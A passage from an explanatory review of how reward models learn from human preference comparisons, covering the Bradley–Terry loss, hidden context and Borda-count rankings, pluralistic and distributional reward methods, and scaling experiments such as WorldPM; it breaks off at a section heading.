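# How model size and data size affect alignment to diverse human preferences

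## How language models learn from preferences, and what it means for preferences to be diverse

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, in which developers adjust the model's answers to fit human judgements about which answer is better. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Developers gather many such comparisons, usually from many people, and in most cases fit a single model to all of them. But people disagree about how long, blunt and cautious an answer should be, and about what it should say on politics or religion. Few studies have measured what happens to these disagreements as the model or the number of comparisons grows, and their results do not all agree.

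A base model, which is a language model that has only been pre-trained on text, mostly just continues the text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the type of calendar year. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, known as post-training, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, and stops. Lambert divides post-training into instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format; preference tuning, which shapes style and other qualities that are hard to write down; and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Disagreement between people matters most in preference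 tuning, because no program can settle which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better (Lambert's example) the way it can check a sum.

### From a comparison to a score

Each comparison consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Developers first use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives a score to any prompt and answer. They usually start from a language model and add one small layer that converts its final internal state into a single number.

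The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It assumes that every item i has some positive strength p_i, and that a judge prefers i to j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If one writes each strength as an exponential, p_i = e^(r_i), and divides top and bottom by e^(r_i), the expression becomes

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

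The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score leaves the probability unchanged.

Training then searches for scores that make the recorded choices likely. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

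loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected).

If the reward model scores the preferred answer two points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the rejected answer two points higher, the loss is 2.13. This large penalty for confident mistakes limits the score difference when people disagree. If 70 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, for example, the average loss is lowest when A scores about 0.85 points higher, which corresponds to a probability of 0.70. The score difference can therefore reflect the size of a majority but not who belongs to it, because the formula includes no information about the person judging. Later work calls such missing information hidden context.

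### From a score to a model's answers

Developers can use the reward model's scores in several ways to train the policy, which is the model that writes answers. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the policy's answers, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty if the policy drifts too far from the starting model.

Rejection sampling is simpler. The policy generates several answers to each prompt (Lambert reports 10 to 30 or more in successful cases), the reward model scores them, and developers fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring answers. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the policy is trained on the one that scored 0.7. Best-of-N sampling selects an answer the same way, but does so when a user sends a prompt and doesn't change the policy's parameters. Other methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward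 model and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

When training uses a reward model, the policy learns about people's preferences only through the reward model's scores. If a minority view does not affect those scores, the policy cannot learn it this way.

### Size, data and two ways to grade a reward model

Model size is the number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts, and is usually given in billions (B). Data size is the number of comparisons, not the number of people who made them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers written with and without access to their personal details. The study kept 821 judgements from 87 participants, or about nine each. Doubling the data could mean adding another 87 people or collecting about nine more judgements from each of the same participants.

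A scaling law is a claim about the shape of improvement. As parameters, data or computing power grow, the error falls along a smooth curve, which researchers can fit on small models and extend to large ones. A common form is

error = E + A / N^α,

where N is the number of parameters or of training examples, and E, A and α are constants that researchers estimate from measurements. With α = 0.3, ten times the parameters halve whatever error lies above E. The floor E stays where it is. For preferences the floor matters a good deal: if 70 of 100 people prefer one answer, a model that cannot tell these people apart will be wrong about 30 of them at any size. Only new information can get it lower.

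The usual grade for a reward model is accuracy: the share of held-back comparisons in which the answer that the person chose gets the higher score. Accuracy ignores margins, so a lead of 0.1 counts as much as a lead of 10. Expected calibration error (ECE) grades the margins. One converts each score difference into a confidence with the sigmoid, sorts the predictions into bins by confidence (ten bins of equal width, for example), and compares each bin's average confidence with how often its predictions were right:

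ECE = the sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

Two reward models can have the same accuracy but different ECEs. Suppose models P and Q each rank 70 of 100 pairs correctly, but P's confidence is 0.70 on every prediction and Q's is 0.95. Each model's predictions all fall in one bin, so its ECE is the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, which is 0 for P and 0.25 for Q. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, found a smaller difference in practice when they trained two Llama 2 7B reward models on the same mixture of datasets but weighted the sources differently. The accuracies were 72.40% and 72.32%, while the ECEs were 0.0284 and 0.0143, respectively.

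A low ECE does not show that a model can tell settled comparisons from contested ones. A third model, R, could give confidence 0.9 to 50 of the pairs and get 45 right, then give confidence 0.5 to the other 50 and get 25 right. Like P, R would have 70% accuracy and an ECE of 0. But R would separate settled comparisons from contested ones, while P needs to know only the average to be perfectly calibrated. Accuracy and ECE don't measure this difference, and neither requires a model to know who disagrees.

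### Three things that go by the name of diversity

Papers use the phrase "diverse preferences" for at least three different things, and there is no reason to expect scale to affect them all in the same way.

Preferences can differ between datasets or tasks. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate reward model, based on the small open model Pythia-1.4B, on each of five sources: comparisons of summaries, of answers that draw on web pages, of open-source assistant conversations, and of answers judged for helpfulness or for harmlessness. On the harmlessness comparisons, training on harmlessness data shifted the rewards in one direction and training on any of the other four sources shifted them in another. Some of that difference surely reflects taste, and some reflects the fact that judging a summary is a different task from judging a refusal. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring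 which traits annotators reward, found similar differences. Votes in general chatbot-arena data did not appear to favour politer answers, whereas those in the other datasets did. Heavily structured formatting was common in the arena data and rare in PRISM, a dataset built around value-laden conversations, which *Feedback Forensics* attributes largely to subject matter. A larger reward model has a fair chance of learning differences of this sort because the prompt often indicates the source. For example, a request to summarise a post does not look like a request for help with something dangerous.

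In a second sense, preferences are diverse when people disagree about the same item. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examined four annotators who had each judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their pairwise agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.31 to 0.41. One annotator used "neutral" more than the others did, and another used "contradiction" most. These are judgements about logic, so they don't directly measure which chatbot answers people like, but they do show stable differences between individuals on identical material. Extra parameters can do little to help a model predict such differences, because the text of two answers doesn't show which annotator is reading them.

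A few datasets include information about the people who judge the answers. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes two, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose participants were recruited for social and cultural variety and which contain extensive information about them. PRISM's participants rate each answer from 1 to 100, while Community Alignment's pick the best of four. In both datasets, participants judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves, so differences between two people's judgments may come partly from what they asked.

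The same person can also give different answers to the same comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same side in 51 of them, or 68%. The figure was 74% where the original preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight. With so few participants, these percentages could easily move by ten points in a larger sample. If a person picks the side they lean towards with probability 0.8 on each occasion, independently, two sessions will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A predictor with complete knowledge of that person's leanings would then be right only 80% of the time.

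Conflicting labels can reflect inconsistent annotators as well as diverse preferences, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue against treating the two as the same. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that they form preferences on the spot from whatever is salient. In the paper's analysis of PRISM and a dataset of harm ratings, removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. These are large effects, but the filter may have removed people with different views along with the noise. The position paper also describes a disagreement that no consistency check would catch, in which one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally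 supportive, and each applies their own reading faithfully. A model that learned to imitate both would preserve the misunderstanding, which should instead be fixed by asking a clearer question.

### What a model should do with disagreement

Even when developers have data that captures real disagreement, they still have to decide what they want from the model. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out three aims. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets.

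Under Overton pluralism, named after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion, the model should cover the reasonable views, which here are to expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access. Under steerable pluralism, it should adapt faithfully to a stated view, for instance by reasoning from the view that access for people with limited mobility comes first. Under distributional pluralism, its answers should match the share of a population that holds each view. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, repeated sampling should produce the three answers at about those rates.

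Success at one of these aims is poor evidence of success at another. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, put 434 contested yes-or-no questions to Llama 2 7B and to its chat version, five times each. The base model mostly answered yes or no. The chat version mostly presented both sides, and its answers varied far less from one sample to the next. Post-training had therefore widened the range of views within a single answer but narrowed the spread across answers. The models are small and now old, and GPT-4 sorted the answers.

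A model can also match a population's overall shares without representing any group within it. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still correctly predicts 50% for the population, but it would be badly wrong if asked to answer as a member of either group. In another of their examples, people split 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total error is small, even though the model leaves out the view of one person in ten.

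Ordinary preference training pursues none of these aims directly. It rewards whichever answer scores best, so it will produce balanced answers to the extent that annotators like them, a possibility Sorensen and colleagues also raise. In the earlier example of 100 people who split 70 to 30, more comparisons will make the estimate of the 70% share more precise, and a larger reward model may fit it more closely across many kinds of prompt. Does either one also lead the model to represent the other 30 people and what they would rather have read, or does scale only improve the estimate of the average?

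## What one reward score learns when people disagree

If a developer had unlimited comparisons and a reward model large enough to fit any pattern in them, errors from small samples and small networks would disappear. Any remaining error would come from using one score for people who disagree.

Take a single prompt with two answers, A and B, and let 60% of people prefer A. If A leads by d points, the average loss per vote is

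loss(d) = −0.6 ln σ(d) − 0.4 ln σ(−d).

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − 0.6, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.6, at a gap of d = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The loss there is 0.673 nats (natural-log units). A model that scored both answers equally would have a loss of 0.693, so learning the population's split exactly lowers the loss by only 0.02. Accuracy on individual votes cannot exceed 60%.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives a general lower bound on the loss. If a share p of people prefer one answer in a pair, the loss on that pair cannot be lower than the entropy of the split, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0.693 for an even split and zero when everyone agrees. The average of these minimums over all pairs is the minimum loss for the dataset. If test loss on subjective questions stays flat as the model grows, it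 may therefore be close to its minimum, though the flatness alone doesn't prove it.

A model can reach a lower minimum loss if it also receives information about the voters. Suppose the 60% who prefer A and the 40% who prefer B are two separate groups. A model that knows each voter's group can score A far above B for the first group and B far above A for the second, which brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero and the accuracy to 100%. Real groups are rarely unanimous. If 80% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one prefer A, the overall share is still 60%, but a model that knows the group can reach a loss of 0.545 and an accuracy of 76%.

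### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed, or random mistakes they made when tired. Training on pooled judgements puts the majority's choice ahead when there are two answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with three or more, it ranks them by Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule that scores each answer by its average share of wins against the others.

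The theorem applies to a finite set of answers, such as the candidate answers to one prompt. It assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each answer any score. Under those conditions, one answer scores higher than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

The proof starts from the fact that at the lowest loss, a small change in any single score makes no difference. For answer A, this means

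sum over the other answers c of σ(r_A − r_c) = sum over the other answers c of P(A preferred to c).

The left side is A's total predicted win rate, and the right side is its total actual win rate. Training therefore makes each answer's predicted total match its actual total, but the predictions for individual contests can still be wrong. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted total, so the answer with the larger actual total must have the higher score. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the identity to Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it.

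Now suppose that 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A gets 60% of the votes against B and 60% against C, a total of 1.2. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, a total of 1.4. C gets 0.4. B wins the Borda count, even though most people prefer A to B. Solving the equations above gives scores of about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, which imply the following predictions.

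| Contest | Actual share | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 78% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, and the prediction for A against B is on the wrong side of 50%. More data won't correct this, because score gaps have to add up. To match the votes, A would need a lead of 0.405 over B and the same lead over C. B and C would then have equal scores, yet everyone prefers B to C. The best compromise has an average loss of 0.56 over the three contests, above the entropy floor of 0.45.

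Dong and colleagues split this kind of excess loss into two parts. One comes from a representation too coarse to distinguish between answers, and a richer representation reduces it. The other comes from preference patterns that no single score can fit. In their simplest case, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Three groups can produce this cycle even if each group's ranking is consistent, and the best single score rates all three answers equally.

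They measured both parts of the loss, from coarseness and from inconsistency, on synthetic votes and on real judgements of jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues, using representations of increasing dimension. As the dimension rose, the loss from coarseness fell and the loss from inconsistency grew, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. A finer representation of the kind they assume can reproduce every score that a coarser one allowed, so with ideal fitting its total loss cannot be higher. That minimum presumably reflects limits in how they fitted the scores, and the dimension of a representation isn't the same as a model's size, so the results don't show that larger reward models handle disagreement worse.

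### When the ranking matches average utility

One standard for judging the Borda ranking is average utility, which is how much an answer is worth to each person, averaged over everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ranking answers by average utility gives the same order as the Borda ranking if hidden context acts like noise, shifting each answer's utility by an independent random amount from the same distribution (with a mild condition on its shape). This assumption describes careless annotators fairly well but fits value disagreements badly, because people differ far more over how good a partisan answer is than over how good a recipe is.

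Their counterexample has three answers, X, Y and Z. X has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Y has a utility of 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and Z has a utility of 2 for everyone. X has the highest average utility, at 6, compared with 2.8 for Y and 2 for Z. X also wins 60% of the vote against each of the others. But Y wins 90% against Z, so adding up each answer's vote shares gives 1.2 for X, 1.3 for Y and 0.5 for Z, and pooled training puts Y first. This happens because Borda count replaces each person's utility for an answer with the share of answers it beats for that person. For someone who values the three at 10, 3 and 2, the step from 3 to 10 counts no more than the step from 2 to 3.

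A better algorithm can't recover how strongly people prefer one option from the same votes. Suppose half of a population gains 3 points from B over A and the other half loses 1. In a second population, half gains 1 point and half loses 3. B is better on average in the first population and worse in the second, but the votes split evenly in both, so any method that receives only anonymous votes must return the same ranking for both.

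### A distribution of scores

If one number per answer hides disagreement, a reward model could output more than one number. In distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, the model gives each answer a range of possible scores. One version outputs a mean μ and a spread s for each answer, and its loss when an annotator prefers A to B is

loss = −ln Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

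where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over ten fixed score levels. The spread represents disagreement caused by hidden context, so it need not shrink as data accumulate.

The test used HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward models, all based on Llama 2 7B, did not receive the criterion behind each label. Each model then scored 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which a model scored the harmful answer higher. Helpfulness accuracy is measured on harmless prompts.

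| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, using the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, using the 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
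| Ten levels, using the 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributions detected the mixture. In the mean-and-spread version, the answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in utility for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness labels, but 0.53 when the two were combined. Jailbreaks fell only when each answer was judged by the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that people disagree about. With 187 pairs, the fall from 25.1% to 20.3% could easily be chance, while the fall to 13.4% is less likely to be.

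According to an appendix, the original labels let the combined models infer the criterion from the prompt. Most prompts in the harmlessness part tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the models learned to judge responses to those by harmlessness and the rest by helpfulness. To hide the criterion, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one, so the experiment shows what happens when context is hidden. The abandoned first attempt still matters for the question of scale, because it shows that an ordinary 7B reward model can find context that the text reveals.

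A spread also leaves out how the scores of different responses are related. The loss above treats the scores of A and B as independent draws, so it can't represent that the people who love A are the same people who hate B.

### A set of reward functions that split like the population

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) keeps those links by training several reward functions, each with its own consistent ranking and a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that rank one answer above the other equals the share of annotators who prefer it. In the three-answer example, a function ranking A, B, C with weight 0.6 and another ranking B, C, A with weight 0.4 reproduce all three vote shares exactly, which no single score could do.

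A small set of reward functions is provably enough for a good approximation. For an average squared error of ε, the number of functions needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, regardless of how many annotators there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. The practical method instead adds one function at a time and trains each on the error that the previous ones left.

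The method requires several votes on each comparison, but not the voters' identities. Four datasets met this condition, with averages of 3.5 to 10 ratings per pair, although the ratings in one of them came from models. Sets of two to four reward functions based on Llama 3 8B already had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward function, and the gains levelled off at around six functions. The comparison favours the sets because it treats the single function as casting an all-or-nothing vote. On a 60/40 pair, such a vote has a squared error of at least 0.16, but a single score passed through the sigmoid could predict 0.6 and have no error on that pair. The advantage of a set is that it provides several coherent rankings, each of which can train its own policy.

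Matching the vote share on every pair still doesn't determine how individuals rank the answers. If half of a population ranks A, B, C and half ranks C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank B, C, A and half rank A, C, B. B is nobody's favourite in the first population and C is nobody's favourite in the second, but pairwise shares cannot distinguish the two. Halpern and his co-authors accept this limit and aim for any set that fits the shares. To learn which answers people put first, developers would have to ask them to rank the answers or pick the best of several.

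### How much one policy needs to know about the annotators

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) studies what information a developer needs to train a single policy that serves users well on average. It divides users into types, each with its own reward function, and seeks the policy with the highest average reward across types, subject to the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. It focuses on direct methods such as Direct Preference Optimization.

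Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility result above, showing that anonymous comparisons are not enough under any continuous model of how reward differences affect choices. Standard training wrongly treats the average of many people's choice probabilities as the choice probability of an average person. The two differ because the sigmoid is curved, and the main correction depends on how much the reward gap varies across users.

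Two judgements from the same person make it possible to estimate that variation. Suppose votes between A and B split evenly. If everyone is indifferent and picks at random, a randomly chosen person asked twice will choose A both times with probability 25%. If half the people always choose A and the other half always choose B, that probability is 50%. The two judgements can be about different comparisons, since a separate model can learn the pattern across many such pairs. In a toy world with 40 possible prompts and 40 possible answers, the corrected method moved the policy towards the answers with the highest average reward, which the standard method had missed.

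If every comparison has a label from every type, a method can find the best policy exactly, but it has to discard much of the data. Suppose that one type's reward for A is 3 points above its reward for B, and another type's is 1 point below. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both choose A about 25.6% of the time and both choose B about 3.5% of the time. The ratio of these rates is about 7.4, or e², and the exponent is the sum of the two reward gaps, 3 − 1 = 2. The average gap can therefore be calculated from unanimous votes alone. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct loss of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. The usable share of the data shrinks as the number of types grows.

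Shirali and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for three simulated types of people, who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. The unanimous-vote method raised the reward model's agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%, and the policy's from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the simulation kept drawing labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so these gains don't account for the discarded votes. As a practical alternative, the researchers suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the models' scores, and relabeling the data with the result. This uses all the votes but requires knowing who cast them.

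The survey by Halpern and colleagues reports a similar result from other work: under certain structural assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the whole distribution of voter types, but one is not. So 100,000 comparisons can support different conclusions depending on whether 100,000 people made one each or 50,000 people made two each, provided that the dataset records which comparisons came from the same person.

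### Is the Borda count a reasonable compromise?

The rule that pooled training happens to follow is arguably sensible. In the three-answer example, A is the last choice of 40% of people, while B is everyone's first or second choice, so a developer who must ship one answer might well prefer B. Halpern and colleagues note in the survey that Borda count tends to select answers that no group strongly objects to. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 overview, also describes it as favouring consensus candidates, but lists its known failures to follow majorities. I would not call such a failure an error in itself, because people can reasonably disagree about whether A or B should win.

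B's victory depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40. With C, B wins only if C makes up more than a fifth of the answers that annotators see. To check how common this is, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 Pew survey questions and computed Borda rankings under different mixes of options. The ranking could change for 306 questions (20%), and the top choice for 136. These are calculations from a fitted choice model, and no reward model was trained on the result, but unlimited data would not remove the effect. A language model that produces many paraphrases of one answer can also affect the ranking, because it changes what every other answer is compared against.

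Sometimes there is no middle option. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot can either mention the grants or leave them out. With only two options, Borda count is the same as majority rule, so the chatbot learns to leave out information that a minority badly needs. Even when a middle option exists, few people may want it. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one type of user strongly favours long summaries, another strongly favours short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries narrowly win the Borda count, although long and short ones both have a higher average reward.

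*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures such losses as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the trained policy delivers. As the survey states the result, the worst case for pooled training grows at least in proportion to η, which measures how sharply people's choices follow their utilities. With one comparison per annotator, every rule has a worst case of at least about half that. Some of the loss therefore comes from having so little data from each annotator, and some comes from the rule. These worst cases are a poor guide to the loss on typical prompts.

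Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport. If the 60% who rank A, B, C claimed to rank A, C, B instead, B's total would drop from 1.4 to 0.8 and A would win with 1.2. Developers can also change the outcome unintentionally. Many replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. According to the survey, this changes the rule to one that ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win. Under that rule, A comes first and the 40% have no influence.

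The results above assume a model that can give every answer its own score. Real reward models share parameters across answers, and the survey describes a proof that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the other. Later work extends this result to richer models. A larger reward model can separate answers more freely, so it may avoid some of these failures and come closer to the Borda ranking. In the three-answer example, that ranking still puts B above A, even though 60% of voters prefer A.

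## What more preference data improves

Comparisons from paid annotators are expensive, so studying a wide range of preference dataset sizes requires a cheaper source. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used votes on public forums. The team, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen group, collected about 15 million comparisons and used them to train reward models with 1.5B, 7B and 72B parameters.

The votes come from StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down. For each question, the researchers sampled two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes, plus one if the asker accepted the answer) and labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. In one training example, a beginner asks where to start freelancing as a web developer, and the preferred answer has 11 upvotes while the rejected one has 8. The researchers trained the models, all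 Qwen2.5, on these pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. They used each pair only once, so every training step added new data.

The choice of forum affected how well models predicted preferences. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained a 7B model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites and checked how well it predicted votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Accuracy was 62.8% with StackExchange data, 60.2% with Quora and 55.1% with Reddit. Training only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board gave 62.9%. Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that general human preferences transfer across domains. The model probably learned a preference for careful and complete answers, which most people share, since it could learn little about humour or politics from votes on proofs.

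### Three kinds of test, three kinds of curve

The researchers tracked the loss on 12 test sets during training. Three of the sets are adversarial, meaning the rejected answer either contains planted factual errors or reads well but is off-topic or incomplete. On these three, the loss fell as a power law at all three model sizes.

Six of the tests are objective, meaning that one answer is verifiably right and the other wrong. They cover coding, mathematics, general and scientific knowledge, and following instructions. On these tests, the benefit of more data depended on model size. The 1.5B model improved on none of the six. The 7B model improved weakly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, including a set of graduate-level science questions. The 72B model improved on all six.

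The last three are subjective, with labels from Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators (in the HelpSteer2 dataset), and GPT-4. The loss on these soon levelled off or even rose, whatever the model's size. The 1.5B model differed clearly from the 7B and 72B models, which did not differ notably from each other.

As it trained on the 15 million votes, the largest model kept getting better at recognising mistakes, but after an early point it did not measurably improve at predicting which of two acceptable answers people prefer.

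### Is the flat curve just disagreement?

One possible explanation is that the models had already reached the lowest loss possible given how much people disagree. This is plausible because each label in the Chatbot Arena test set is one user's vote. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the set has 16,038 comparisons from 6,120 people. A model that predicts the average user's preference must get many of those votes wrong. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) examined votes from the same platform on creative and everyday prompts and found no unified preference behind them.

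Disagreement limits how accurately any model can predict the Arena votes, but the models had not reached that limit. After training on 2 million StackExchange pairs, a 7B model predicted 63.1% of the votes. A 7B model that Wang, Lin and colleagues trained on a different dataset of 800,000 comparisons predicted 65.5%, and a 72B model trained on that same dataset predicted 67.6%. At least four more percentage points of accuracy were therefore possible, but adding StackExchange data did not achieve them. Disagreement cannot explain why the curve flattened where it did.

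A rising loss can come from overconfidence but not from disagreement. Suppose a model ranks 63% of pairs the way voters did. If its confidence is 0.63 on every pair, its loss is 0.66 nats. If further training widens the score gaps until its confidence is 0.80, with the same accuracy, the loss rises to 0.74, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by scoring all answers equally. A model trained on clear-cut forum verdicts could easily become overconfident on closer calls. Rescaling the scores to suit each test set removes this effect. Wang, Lin and colleagues did this in their analysis of style, and the losses were lower but still did not improve with more data.

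### Style control

The researchers favour the explanation that many people who vote on chatbot answers like them long and heavily formatted, while the forum models relied less on length and formatting as training went on. On tests where voters reward those features, a model could therefore become better at judging content without scoring higher.

Style control is a way to check this. For each pair, let D be the difference between the model's two scores, and let Z list the differences in four features: length, and the number of lists, headings and bold passages. One then fits weights α and β so that

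αD + βZ

predicts the recorded choices as well as possible through the sigmoid. The term βZ gives every model the best available correction for the voters' taste in style, so a model no longer loses points for being indifferent to length. What separates the models after that is mostly how well they judge everything else.

With this correction, the 72B model did better than the 7B model, except on GPT-4's labels, where it stayed slightly behind. So the uncorrected results had hidden some of the benefit of model size. The curves still didn't improve with more data, which Wang, Lin and colleagues call an open question.

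A second experiment shows how much the measured benefit of more preference data can depend on the judge. The researchers generated 256 answers to each prompt in two benchmarks, used WorldPM to select one, and had a language model judge the selected answers. As WorldPM was trained on more data, it selected shorter answers. On Arena Hard, where the judge's instructions mention conciseness, the results kept improving until about 10 million pairs. On Alpaca Eval, where the judge is told to choose the best output from a human perspective, the 72B model's results peaked at 0.6 million pairs.

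HelpSteer2 is hard to explain by style, because style control barely changed its flat curve. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) reports a correlation of only 0.08 between an answer's length and its rated helpfulness, so there was little preference for length to correct. Disagreement among raters is also a poor explanation, because the dataset excludes much of it. Wang, Dong and colleagues collected up to five ratings per answer, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the roughly 10% of samples where the helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points on a five-point scale. The most likely remaining explanation is that forum voters and trained annotators reward different things, in ways that length and formatting don't capture.

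Evidence from creative writing supports the same conclusion. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 32B judge on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, and it agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of unseen pairs. Those pairs came from a dataset filtered by vote margin, so they were easier to predict than single votes on chatbot answers. Still, a model can learn a good deal about a subjective preference from a small number of comparisons if they come from the people whose preferences it must predict.

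*Beyond Correctness* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed group and the research community M-A-P, contains 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. Both texts in each pair are free of obvious errors and roughly similar in length, so reward models can't rely on those cues. Four reward models that output a single score averaged 52.7%, barely better than chance. In Chinese, a 27B model scored 51.2% and an 8B model 52.0%. (In English, the 27B model's results are almost identical, genre by genre, to those of an unrelated 7B model, which suggests a copying error.) The preferences were predictable, since a 7B model that writes out its reasoning before choosing reached 81.8% in English. The four single-score models had apparently learned from their preference data to spot errors more than to judge writing.

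### What a vote total leaves out

The way StackExchange answers are labeled also limits what a model can learn from more data. Each label is based on net votes, which combine the votes of all users, so adding more pairs cannot show that one group of users consistently prefers a different kind of answer.

Training even discards the size of the lead, so an answer one vote ahead gets the same label as an answer fifty ahead. In a separate test, a model learned what most people like about as well from pairs with a lead of one or two votes as from pairs with a lead of 11 or more. Accuracy on the Arena votes was 63.1% and 62.5%, respectively.

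The researchers first suspected that many of the forum labels were noise. They used existing reward models to score 2 million StackExchange pairs and removed the pairs whose scores contradicted the votes. This raised accuracy on the Arena votes from 63.1% to 63.7% at best, so contradictory labels were not the main obstacle. In another run, they trained models only on pairs that such a filter would remove. These models behaved almost like the ordinary ones with their choices reversed. They agreed with about 38% of the Arena votes, so reversing all their choices would give 62%.

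Wang, Lin and colleagues take this as a reason to treat contradictory votes as genuine preferences and keep them, but the experiment can't show whether the votes are genuine. Even if the rejected pairs were mistakes, training on them would produce the same reversed preferences, because the filter rejected pairs for disagreeing with its reward model. Keeping these pairs does avoid copying that reward model's preferences. But training on all the pairs together still fits one score to both sets, and where they conflict, the larger set will mostly determine the score.

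### Minority patterns are learned late

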